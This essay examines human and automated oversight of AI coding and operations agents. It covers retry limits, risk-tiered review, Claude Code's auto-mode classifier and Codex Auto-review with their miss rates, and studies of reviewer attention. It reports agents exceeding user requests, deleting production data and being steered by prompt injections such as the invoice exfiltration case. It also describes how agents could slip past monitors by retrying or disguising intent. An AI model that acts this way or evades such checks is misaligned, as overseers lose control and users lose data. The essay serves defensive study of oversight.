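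The check on agents is weaker if an agent can keep trying. Suppose Scientist AI wrongly passes 1% of harmful proposals, and an agent rewrites a harmful proposal after each refusal. If the errors are independent, the agent has about a 40% chance of getting one version through in 50 attempts. A limit of three attempts would reduce that to 3%. So even a very accurate check needs an ordinary rule that counts refusals and limits further attempts.

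### Whether advisers drift towards acting

A tool's honest advice could lead its user to make it an agent. The post *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool told to find the best plan with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The shop's agent could correctly report that failovers wait 15 minutes for approval and recommend that its own account get write access. The engineer can refuse, and an executor with no operation for changing permissions can't grant the request. But the recommendation might be good, and nothing about it would look suspicious.

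People also make this change without prompting. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described routinely writing a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, giving it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator needed "long experience and many errors" to learn how to do this without causing damage. Karnofsky's own proposal allowed the same progression, since he suggested that people could skip some reviews of a tool's data collection once those steps had proved reliable. AWS's DevOps Agent followed a similar path.

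Each of these decisions may be sensible, because a good record is a reason to trust an agent. But the record comes mostly from ordinary cases, while a reviewer is most valuable in rare ones. Summer Yue's agent also had a good record, on an inbox too small to trigger the failure. Companies also withdraw authority, as Replit did when it took away its agent's direct access to live databases after the deletion in 2025. These are single cases, and they don't show how often companies extend an adviser's authority or later regret it.

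Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": people who supervise automated systems do less of the work themselves, lose some of their skill and stop following what the system is doing. They cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If the same happened to the shop's engineer, the agent's recommendations would come to determine what is done, even though its account would still have read-only access.

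This supports the idea of a drift in who decides, but it is weak evidence that advisory systems gain authority. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reviews other people's research and deals mainly with people who supervise agents that already act. It doesn't follow any advice-only system over time or compare one with a gated agent. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising a plan while it runs is much harder than evaluating a search result. An engineer who reads one finished proposal may therefore keep her judgement better than one who answers prompts all day. She is still exposed to some of the biases they review, such as accepting a machine's wrong suggestion, because advice alone can cause them.

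An auditor can detect one kind of drift, in which an agent is given write access, from the permission settings. The other kind, in which a reviewer stops checking the agent's recommendations, is harder to detect because her approvals look the same as they did before.

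## How actions are sorted by risk

An engineer is more likely to keep checking an agent's proposals if she receives only those that could do serious damage. A team that uses risk-tiered review therefore has to decide in advance which actions can run without her review. Five attributes of an action affect that decision.

| Attribute | What it measures | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
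| Reversibility | How fully and quickly someone can undo the action | Restarting a replica | Deleting the orders table when no backup exists |
| Size of the possible loss | The damage if the action goes wrong | A minute of slow pages | Years of order records |
| Effects on outsiders | Whether people who never agreed to the risk bear the harm | Editing an internal dashboard | Emailing every customer |
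| Sensitivity of data | The harm if the data reaches the wrong person | Disk-usage figures | Customers' home addresses |
| Uncertainty | How little the team knows about what the action will do | A restart that has run 500 times | A repair script that nobody has run |

A command's name isn't enough to judge its risk. The same upload of code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether it goes to a private or a public repository. Claude Code therefore checks the destination first, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic graded the harm in past sessions from 0 to 10, based on how reversible and how large it was. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

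Uncertainty is easy to confuse with severity, but an agent can be confident that a case is severe. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), AI agents assessed medical cases and reported risk level and confidence separately. When agents asked for a human despite confidence above 0.90, they had mostly rated the case as high or critical risk. A system that escalated only when its agents were unsure would not have sent those cases to a doctor.

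### When a review is worth its cost

A team can combine the attributes in a short calculation. Let p be the chance that an action does harm if it runs, L the loss if it does, r the reviewer's catch rate, and c the cost of one review, including her time and the delay. If the action runs unreviewed, the expected loss is p × L. If she reviews it, she still misses a share 1 − r of the harmful cases, so the expected cost is p × L × (1 − r) + c. Review is the cheaper option when:

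p × L × r > c

Reversibility, effects on outsiders and the sensitivity of the data mostly change L, while uncertainty makes p harder to estimate. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions she sees (r = 0.5) and each review costs $2.

| Action | p | L | p × L × r | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a database table | 0.001 | $200,000 | $100 | Review it |
| Restart a replica | 0.02 | $50 | $0.50 | Let it run |

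The restart is 20 times as likely to go wrong, but the loss is 4,000 times smaller.

A review can cost far more than $2 in an emergency. If a failing disk costs the shop $100 a minute, waiting 15 minutes for approval costs $1,500. A failover with a 1% chance of causing a $20,000 loss gives p × L × r = $100, so by this rule it should run at once.

The calculation is least reliable for rare disasters. With a loss of $200,000, review pays for itself once p exceeds 1 in 50,000. If the team estimates p for some kind of deletion at 1 in 100,000, the result is $1 and the deletion runs unreviewed. But if the true figure is 3 in 100,000, the result is $3 and the engineer should have reviewed it. No ordinary team has enough experience to notice the two extra failures per 100,000 deletions that change the answer.

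An error that small costs only about a dollar per deletion on average. But a team that has never seen a given disaster could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, each unreviewed deletion costs an average of $98 more than a reviewed one. For actions with a very large possible loss, requiring review every time is safer than relying on an estimate of p.

### Rules, classifiers and users' own permissions

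Fixed rules are the simplest way to sort actions. An executor that allows a restart whenever another replica is healthy applies the same test every time, and an engineer can read the rule beforehand. However, a rule can't account for anything its author didn't foresee. Rules that match the wording of a command are especially fragile. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, doesn't catch the same upload if the agent puts an option between the two words.

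A model classifier is a language model that reads a proposed action and some of its context, then decides whether the action may run. It can distinguish deleting a file the agent created a minute ago from deleting one the user has kept for years, even if the commands look alike. But it makes mistakes, so the team has to measure its error rate, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past it.

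Users can also write their own rules. They know what they want the agent to do, but often write rules to stop the interruptions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts Python or a similar program, which in practice lets the agent run anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found the same habit among a sizable minority of its own staff who use its coding agent.

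Users also write rules as sentences in a file of standing instructions, but *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that built-in controls could enforce fewer than one in six of these rules.

Claude Code's classifier has built-in lists of actions to block, and users can add to them. If a user's list omits the placeholder "$defaults", it replaces the built-in list. A user who tries to tighten security by adding one ban without the placeholder can therefore remove the built-in bans on production releases and on running code straight from the internet.

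### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode combines all three kinds of sorting. It is a gated design, so the agent keeps its write authority. According to Anthropic, the checks run in a fixed order, with a few exceptions:

1. The software applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
2. It allows reads, and edits to files in the project folder.
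3. It sends almost everything else to a classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second examines the same material and reasons through the decision before answering.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations or the results of its tool calls. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier that a deletion is safe, and a prompt injection in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. The agent still reads the web page, so a separate program scans tool results and adds a warning to any that look like an attack.

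This restriction also hides useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for better protection against prompt injection. In its tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results also made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

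By default, auto mode never approves sending private code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Auto mode also blocks production releases, mass deletions from cloud storage and "force pushes", which overwrite a project's shared history. A user can authorise these, but only by naming the action and its target, so "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push.

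Users can set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block actions that violate it. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the limit is lost if compaction removes the message. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction this way. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

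### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions, two of them real and one synthetic.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

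The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Most blocks could still be mistaken, even though the classifier blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were harmful, it would correctly block about 8 and wrongly block about 40. This is a good reason to let the agent try another approach after a block instead of ending the session.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant because it comes from real attempts that went too far. But with only about nine misses in 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up proposed code changes as permission for a force push.

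Retrying weakens this check, as it would weaken Scientist AI's. At a 17% miss rate, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three independent attempts gets through, although repeated attempts at the same action will probably meet the same objection.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it before and after the changes with synthetic attacks hidden in real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The test attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% miss rate for an agent that is merely overeager.

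Auto mode began as an optional preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic based the change partly on an experiment in which auto mode's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. By 12 November it was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although sessions configured for American health-privacy law still started with manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

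### Auto-review in Codex

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a similar feature of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. It has to request approval for anything outside those limits. Auto-review sends the request to a second AI agent instead of the user.

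In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Auto-review reduced the share of actions escalated to the user from 7.2% to 0.03%.

The sandbox makes Codex more like a separated design, because any unapproved action the agent attempts outside it should fail. Claude Code users can combine auto mode with a sandbox too. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the two reviewers also work from different evidence.

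| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reads and edits in the project folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| Agent's messages and tool results | Withheld | Included, except for hidden reasoning |
| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session; then the user gets prompts | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews; then the agent's turn ends |
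| Harmful actions missed in the developer's own tests | 17% of real overeager actions; 5.7% of synthetic leaks | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions; 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

The miss rates come from different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is better. Auto-review has more evidence for checking where a job's name came from, but instructions planted in tool results can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands. They also caution that it isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

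Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products directly by running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the classifier had almost no attacks left to stop. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the products therefore reflects the models more than their reviewers. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

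### When the action is hard to classify

Most actions in ordinary coding are easy to classify, which helps explain auto mode's low rate of false alarms. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a classifier on 125 actions chosen mostly because they were difficult. Some were ambiguous, such as installing a software package, some disguised a dangerous command, and some looked alarming but were harmless. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100.

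A team using such scores picks a threshold and sends every action above it to a human. No threshold worked well on this set. To catch every dangerous action, the system had to escalate nearly all the safe ones. A stronger model could let only a small fraction of the actions run without human review.

Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Some apparent classifier errors may therefore be disagreements about how much risk to accept. A company can settle such disagreements for its own systems with a written policy, but a vendor can't settle them for all its customers.

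Turan calculates the threshold that minimizes the total penalty, counting 1 for a false alarm and 50 for allowing one of the worst actions. With a perfect reviewer, the resulting rule is to escalate any action with more than a 2% chance of being one of the worst. Minimizing the penalty meant escalating almost everything. A lower penalty for allowing the worst actions would change that policy, but avoiding every miss would still mean escalating nearly every safe action.

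This small test used one person's labels and simulated reviewers. It shows that scores can fail on hard cases, but not how often hard cases occur. Escalating every hard case might not help much if reviewers tire as Turan assumes in a separate simulation.

### Letting only reversible actions run automatically

A team can avoid estimating p by letting only reversible actions run without approval. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) propose this for a system that responds to intruders on a computer network. The system gathers information freely. It can quarantine an inbox automatically after a second AI model checks the reasoning, but it needs a human's approval to disconnect a computer from the network. Each proposed action comes with a script to undo it.

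Being able to reverse an action limits the loss only if someone notices the mistake. Suppose a wrong setting costs a shop $5 a minute. If an engineer reverses it after ten minutes, the loss is $50, but if nobody notices over a weekend, it is $14,400. Undoing an action also doesn't always undo its effects. An administrator can release a quarantined email, but the recipient may already have missed a deadline. *SENTINEL-RL* classes disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although someone can reconnect it, presumably because the disruption is so severe. A rule that allows only reversible actions therefore also needs a limit on the damage an action can do before someone reverses it.

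Vallabhaneni and colleagues are inconsistent about which actions need human approval. They describe quarantines as automatic, but also say that the system can't change any infrastructure without human approval. Their experiments measured how well the system detects attacks and how quickly it produces a recommendation, but not whether dividing actions by reversibility prevented harm.

The idea is still sensible, and a team can extend it by making more actions reversible. Railway did this after the PocketOS deletion by delaying deletions for 48 hours. A delayed deletion could reasonably run without approval if someone checks pending deletions daily. No delay can make a data leak reversible, so sending private data outside the company should still require approval.

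### Widening the lane as an agent proves reliable

Meta gives an automated source of code changes more freedom if it has a good record. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. Many of the changes come from an AI agent following a "runbook", a set of instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. To qualify, a runbook needs 60 days without causing a production incident, few reversals or rejections by humans, and a minimum number of completed changes.

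Each change must then pass fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer. Normally only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk scores can qualify, but Meta raises this to 50% for trusted runbooks. Daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes. A human can still reject an approved change during a short delay before it takes effect. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents.

RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of the others. These results show that a large company can run such a system, but not that RADAR reviews better than people, because it handles changes that Meta has already selected as low-risk.

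Sorting changes by risk can produce a large gap in incident rates between flagged and unflagged changes, even if nobody reviews either group. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes contain the remaining 40% of incident-causing changes, so they would cause incidents at less than one-thirteenth the rate of the flagged ones. Meta also raised RADAR's risk threshold from the lowest 25% of changes to the lowest 50%, but the paper gives only overall safety figures, so a reader can't tell whether incidents became more common afterwards.

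Even a fair record on easy actions is weak evidence about rare, dangerous ones. In the worked example, a restart is worth reviewing only if it does harm more than 8% of the time. After 36 restarts without harm, a team can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below that. For the deletion, the threshold is 1 in 50,000, and the same confidence would require about 150,000 deletions without harm. Within weeks, a company can build a record that justifies automatic restarts, but few will ever have one long enough to justify automatic deletions.

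Successful restarts don't show that an agent can safely delete a table, because deleting a table can go wrong in ways that restarting a server can't. A team should therefore keep a separate record for each type of action, as Meta does for each runbook. Each record applies only to the conditions in which the agent earned it. If the vendor replaces the model behind the agent, the team should restrict the agent's permissions again until the new version has its own record.

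## How well people review what they are shown

A team that requires a good record from its agent before trusting it should require the same of its reviewer. The calculation that justified reviewing deletions assumed that the engineer stops half of the harmful actions she sees, but research from 2026 suggests that people often stop far fewer. The share they stop seems to depend on what the screen shows them and how often anything is wrong.

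### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

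The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human check to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The testers' own catch rate was 13.6%, so they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed if people and the classifier made mistakes independently. They caught 6, perhaps because some commands look harmless to both.

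Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Testers who approve everything without reading get through more prompts, so they may have been more common in the late group. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so showing people fewer prompts would not be enough by itself.

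The experiment probably underestimates how many harmful commands careful developers would catch, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or data to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's low rate of false alarms on Anthropic's internal traffic makes it unlikely that the classifier scored well by blocking too much. Even if having something to lose tripled the testers' catch rate, they would stop 41% of the harmful commands, less than half the classifier's share.

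A poor reviewer can still be worth having. In the earlier example, an unreviewed deletion had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $200,000 loss. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful deletions saves an average of $27 per review and costs $2. But she would approve 86% of the harmful ones, so the shop also needs backups and a delay on deletions.

### Plans and single steps

Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely and approve single commands by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

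The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because one plan covers many steps. If a user has a 3% chance of rejecting each step, and the decisions are independent, she has a 39% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁶) of rejecting at least one of 16 steps. Users might object to the same share of tasks whether they review plans or individual steps. They also have more reasons to reject a plan than a single step, such as preferring a different approach. Neither rejection rate measures how many of the rejected actions would have done harm.

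Reviewing a plan saves attention, since the user makes one decision instead of 16 and can object before the agent has done any work. A proposal offers the engineer a similar advantage. But approving a plan gives her control only if the agent has to follow it. A gated agent may depart from a plan after she approves it, while the executor's hash check prevents any departure from an approved proposal.

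### The invoice that looked harmless

A reviewer can read a permission request carefully and still lack the evidence she needs to refuse it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

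Nothing in that request looks wrong, because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The reviewer can recognise the problem only if she knows what the agent put in the file and remembers the user's restriction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because people can see it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

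In one study, 80 unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
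| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The consequence screen in the invoice example quotes the user's restriction and shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, which would now go to the auditor. Each statement links to the log entries that support it. The screen doesn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

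Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the plain prompt. The extra facts account for 22.5 points of the drop, and organising them accounts for the other 8.3. People becoming more cautious in general can't explain most of the improvement, because approvals of legitimate requests fell by only about six points.

The benefit of organising the facts is much less certain than the benefit of supplying them. Hossain and colleagues designed the study mainly to compare the consequence screen with the log, since both contained the same facts. After statistical adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Given the data and the statistical model, the true effect has a 95% chance of lying in that range, so the screen might help a lot or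 not at all. It showed no advantage for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either display. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis, which makes a modest difference like this one harder to trust.

Better evidence roughly doubled the time per decision. For an engineer who answers 100 prompts a day, the total would rise from 27 minutes to 55. If she sees only five high-risk proposals a day, the better evidence would add less than a minute and a half. A team can therefore show her much more evidence for each action without taking much more of her time, if it sends her fewer actions to review.

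The consequence screen needs a reliable record of where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that logs the agent's tool calls and ignores the agent's own description of them. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor links it to the sources of everything that went into it. These links aren't enough on their own in the invoice case, because a legitimate file of totals would also come from the raw rows. The monitor also has to check what the agent did with the rows.

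In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violating requests. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. A check that judges each action separately would probably miss most violations of this kind, however strict it was. When some records were missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80. These were scripted cases, so the monitor might do worse against an attacker who could study it. If it misses a violation, the reviewer may also see a false reassurance.

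### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to check answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. Each participant checked four answers using a standard display with a step-by-step log and screenshots. For another four, the display also listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence.

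| Measure | Standard display | Display with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. With so few participants, the estimates are very imprecise. The reduction in time is compatible with no effect, and the interval for the rise in false confidence only just excludes zero. The study is more useful as a warning about possible problems than as an estimate of how common they are.

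The green check marks may have caused some of the false confidence, because they reflected the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display showed the requirement as met. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant ordering food through an agent similarly trusted a log that showed three items added to the cart, when the cart contained only two.

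A team can reduce this risk by getting facts from a source other than the agent. For instance, before the engineer decides on a failover, the executor could look up replica 2's lag and show her that figure beside the agent's. This would give her an independent check on the current state, but not on the agent's reasons for recommending a failover.

Asking reviewers how confident they are doesn't identify the bad reviews. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked on tasks that contained silent defects, which are faults with no obvious sign. In 34 of 43 tasks where they failed to resolve the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they resolved the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Confidence stayed about as high in the second round, even though they had seen results from broader tests of their earlier work.

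Time was more informative, since participants spent substantially longer on the tasks where they resolved the defect. Some of that time presumably went on fixing the defects, so the result doesn't prove that slower reading finds more of them. But if an engineer approved a failover in three seconds, a team could reasonably question the approval.

### Rare harm is easier to miss

Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were malicious, but an engineer might see only one harmful proposal in several hundred, and people get worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using laboratory searches similar to looking for knives in luggage or tumours in breast X-rays. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when 50%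 of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 together, so half of the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in this later review.

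The effect can be even stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players in a luggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This is a concern for an engineer who must catch a disaster that she may see once in her career.

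Rarity might also help explain why Anthropic's testers did so much worse than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the plain prompt. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a whole session. Another possible reason is that the volunteers only had to judge requests, while the testers were trying to finish coding work.

The best human-factors argument for risk-tiered review is that reviewers probably catch a larger share of harmful actions when they see them more often. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 actions in a month, five of them harmful. An engineer who reviews everything sees one harmful action in every 200 reviews. If the rules send her only 50 actions, including four of the harmful ones, she sees one in about every 12. She will probably catch a larger share of those four, but she can't catch the fifth, which she never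 sees. Research on visual search doesn't show how much her catch rate would improve, because reading a proposal is a different task from scanning an X-ray.

The effect is hard to remove by other means. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that improved detection was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and telling people whether each answer was right. People then found more of the rare targets, but they also raised more false alarms.

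A team could copy this to keep the engineer in practice, by occasionally giving her a batch of proposals that contains several harmful ones and then showing her which she missed. The executor would have to recognise the planted proposals and refuse to run them even if she approved them. To measure her catch rate, the team could plant single harmful proposals in her ordinary queue, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

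Reviewers may miss some problems simply because they answer too quickly. In one set of laboratory searches, people who could correct their last answer caught their own mistakes. The executor could therefore wait a minute before running an approved proposal, giving the engineer time to cancel it. That would help only if she noticed the mistake right away, and during an outage the wait would delay the fix.

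### When the agent has already chosen

Sending the engineer fewer actions doesn't help if she accepts whatever the agent recommends. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, causes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to respond to a problem because the machine didn't report it. For example, if the agent's report leaves out replica 2's growing lag, the engineer might never look at it. In a commission error, she follows bad advice, for example by approving a failover even though the disk graph on her other screen shows that the primary is healthy.

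*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The review also found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, as they usually do for an engineer on call. Requiring a second engineer's approval, or reminding both engineers to be careful, may therefore help less than a team expects.

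Risk-tiered review can cause omission errors of its own. Once the engineer learns that dangerous actions come with a warning, she has reason to assume that actions without one are safe. If she never checks the log of automatic actions, a faulty rule can keep allowing harmful restarts for months.

Advice about what to do seems riskier than information about what is happening. A 2014 meta-analysis compared results from 18 experiments in which people worked with different amounts of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse.

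| Situation | Average correlation | In experiments that crossed from analysis to choosing an action |
|---|---|---|
| The automation works normally | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| The automation breaks down and a person takes over | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More automation helped people while it worked but hurt them when it failed. Both effects were stronger when the automation also chose an action, as the shop's agent does when it recommends a restart, than when it only analysed the situation. The researchers suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation, which helps when they have to take over.

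The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. Only six experiments crossed that line, and apparently just two of them measured how people performed after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real workplaces.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, where a person takes over from a failed system, from error detection, where they notice that its output is wrong. The breakdown figures concern handover. They suggest that if the agent stops working after a year of good recommendations, the shop's engineer may struggle to diagnose an outage herself. They provide less evidence about whether she would notice a bad recommendation, although the meta-analysis also found a weaker tendency for people to lose track of the situation as automation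 increased.

These findings are a reason for the agent to withhold its recommendation at first on the riskiest decisions. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Before a failover, the agent could show the engineer the disk errors, the state of each replica and the available options, and ask her to choose. It would then reveal its own choice, and she would have to explain any disagreement before the executor acted. This would take longer, and she would sometimes choose badly where the agent would have chosen well, so it makes sense for an occasional failover but not for every restart.

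A team can combine this with risk-tiered review. The research on rare targets supports sending the engineer fewer and riskier actions, and the research on automation bias is a reason not to let the agent's recommendation replace her own judgement of them.

### What European law asks of a reviewer

Gaube and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require people to oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, to reduce the dangers that remain after technical safeguards. That class probably includes a system that scores loan applicants, but not the shop's incident agent.

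According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act expects overseers to be able to:

- watch for anomalies and interpret the system's output correctly
- stay alert to automation bias
- intervene in the system's operation, and disregard, override or reverse its output.

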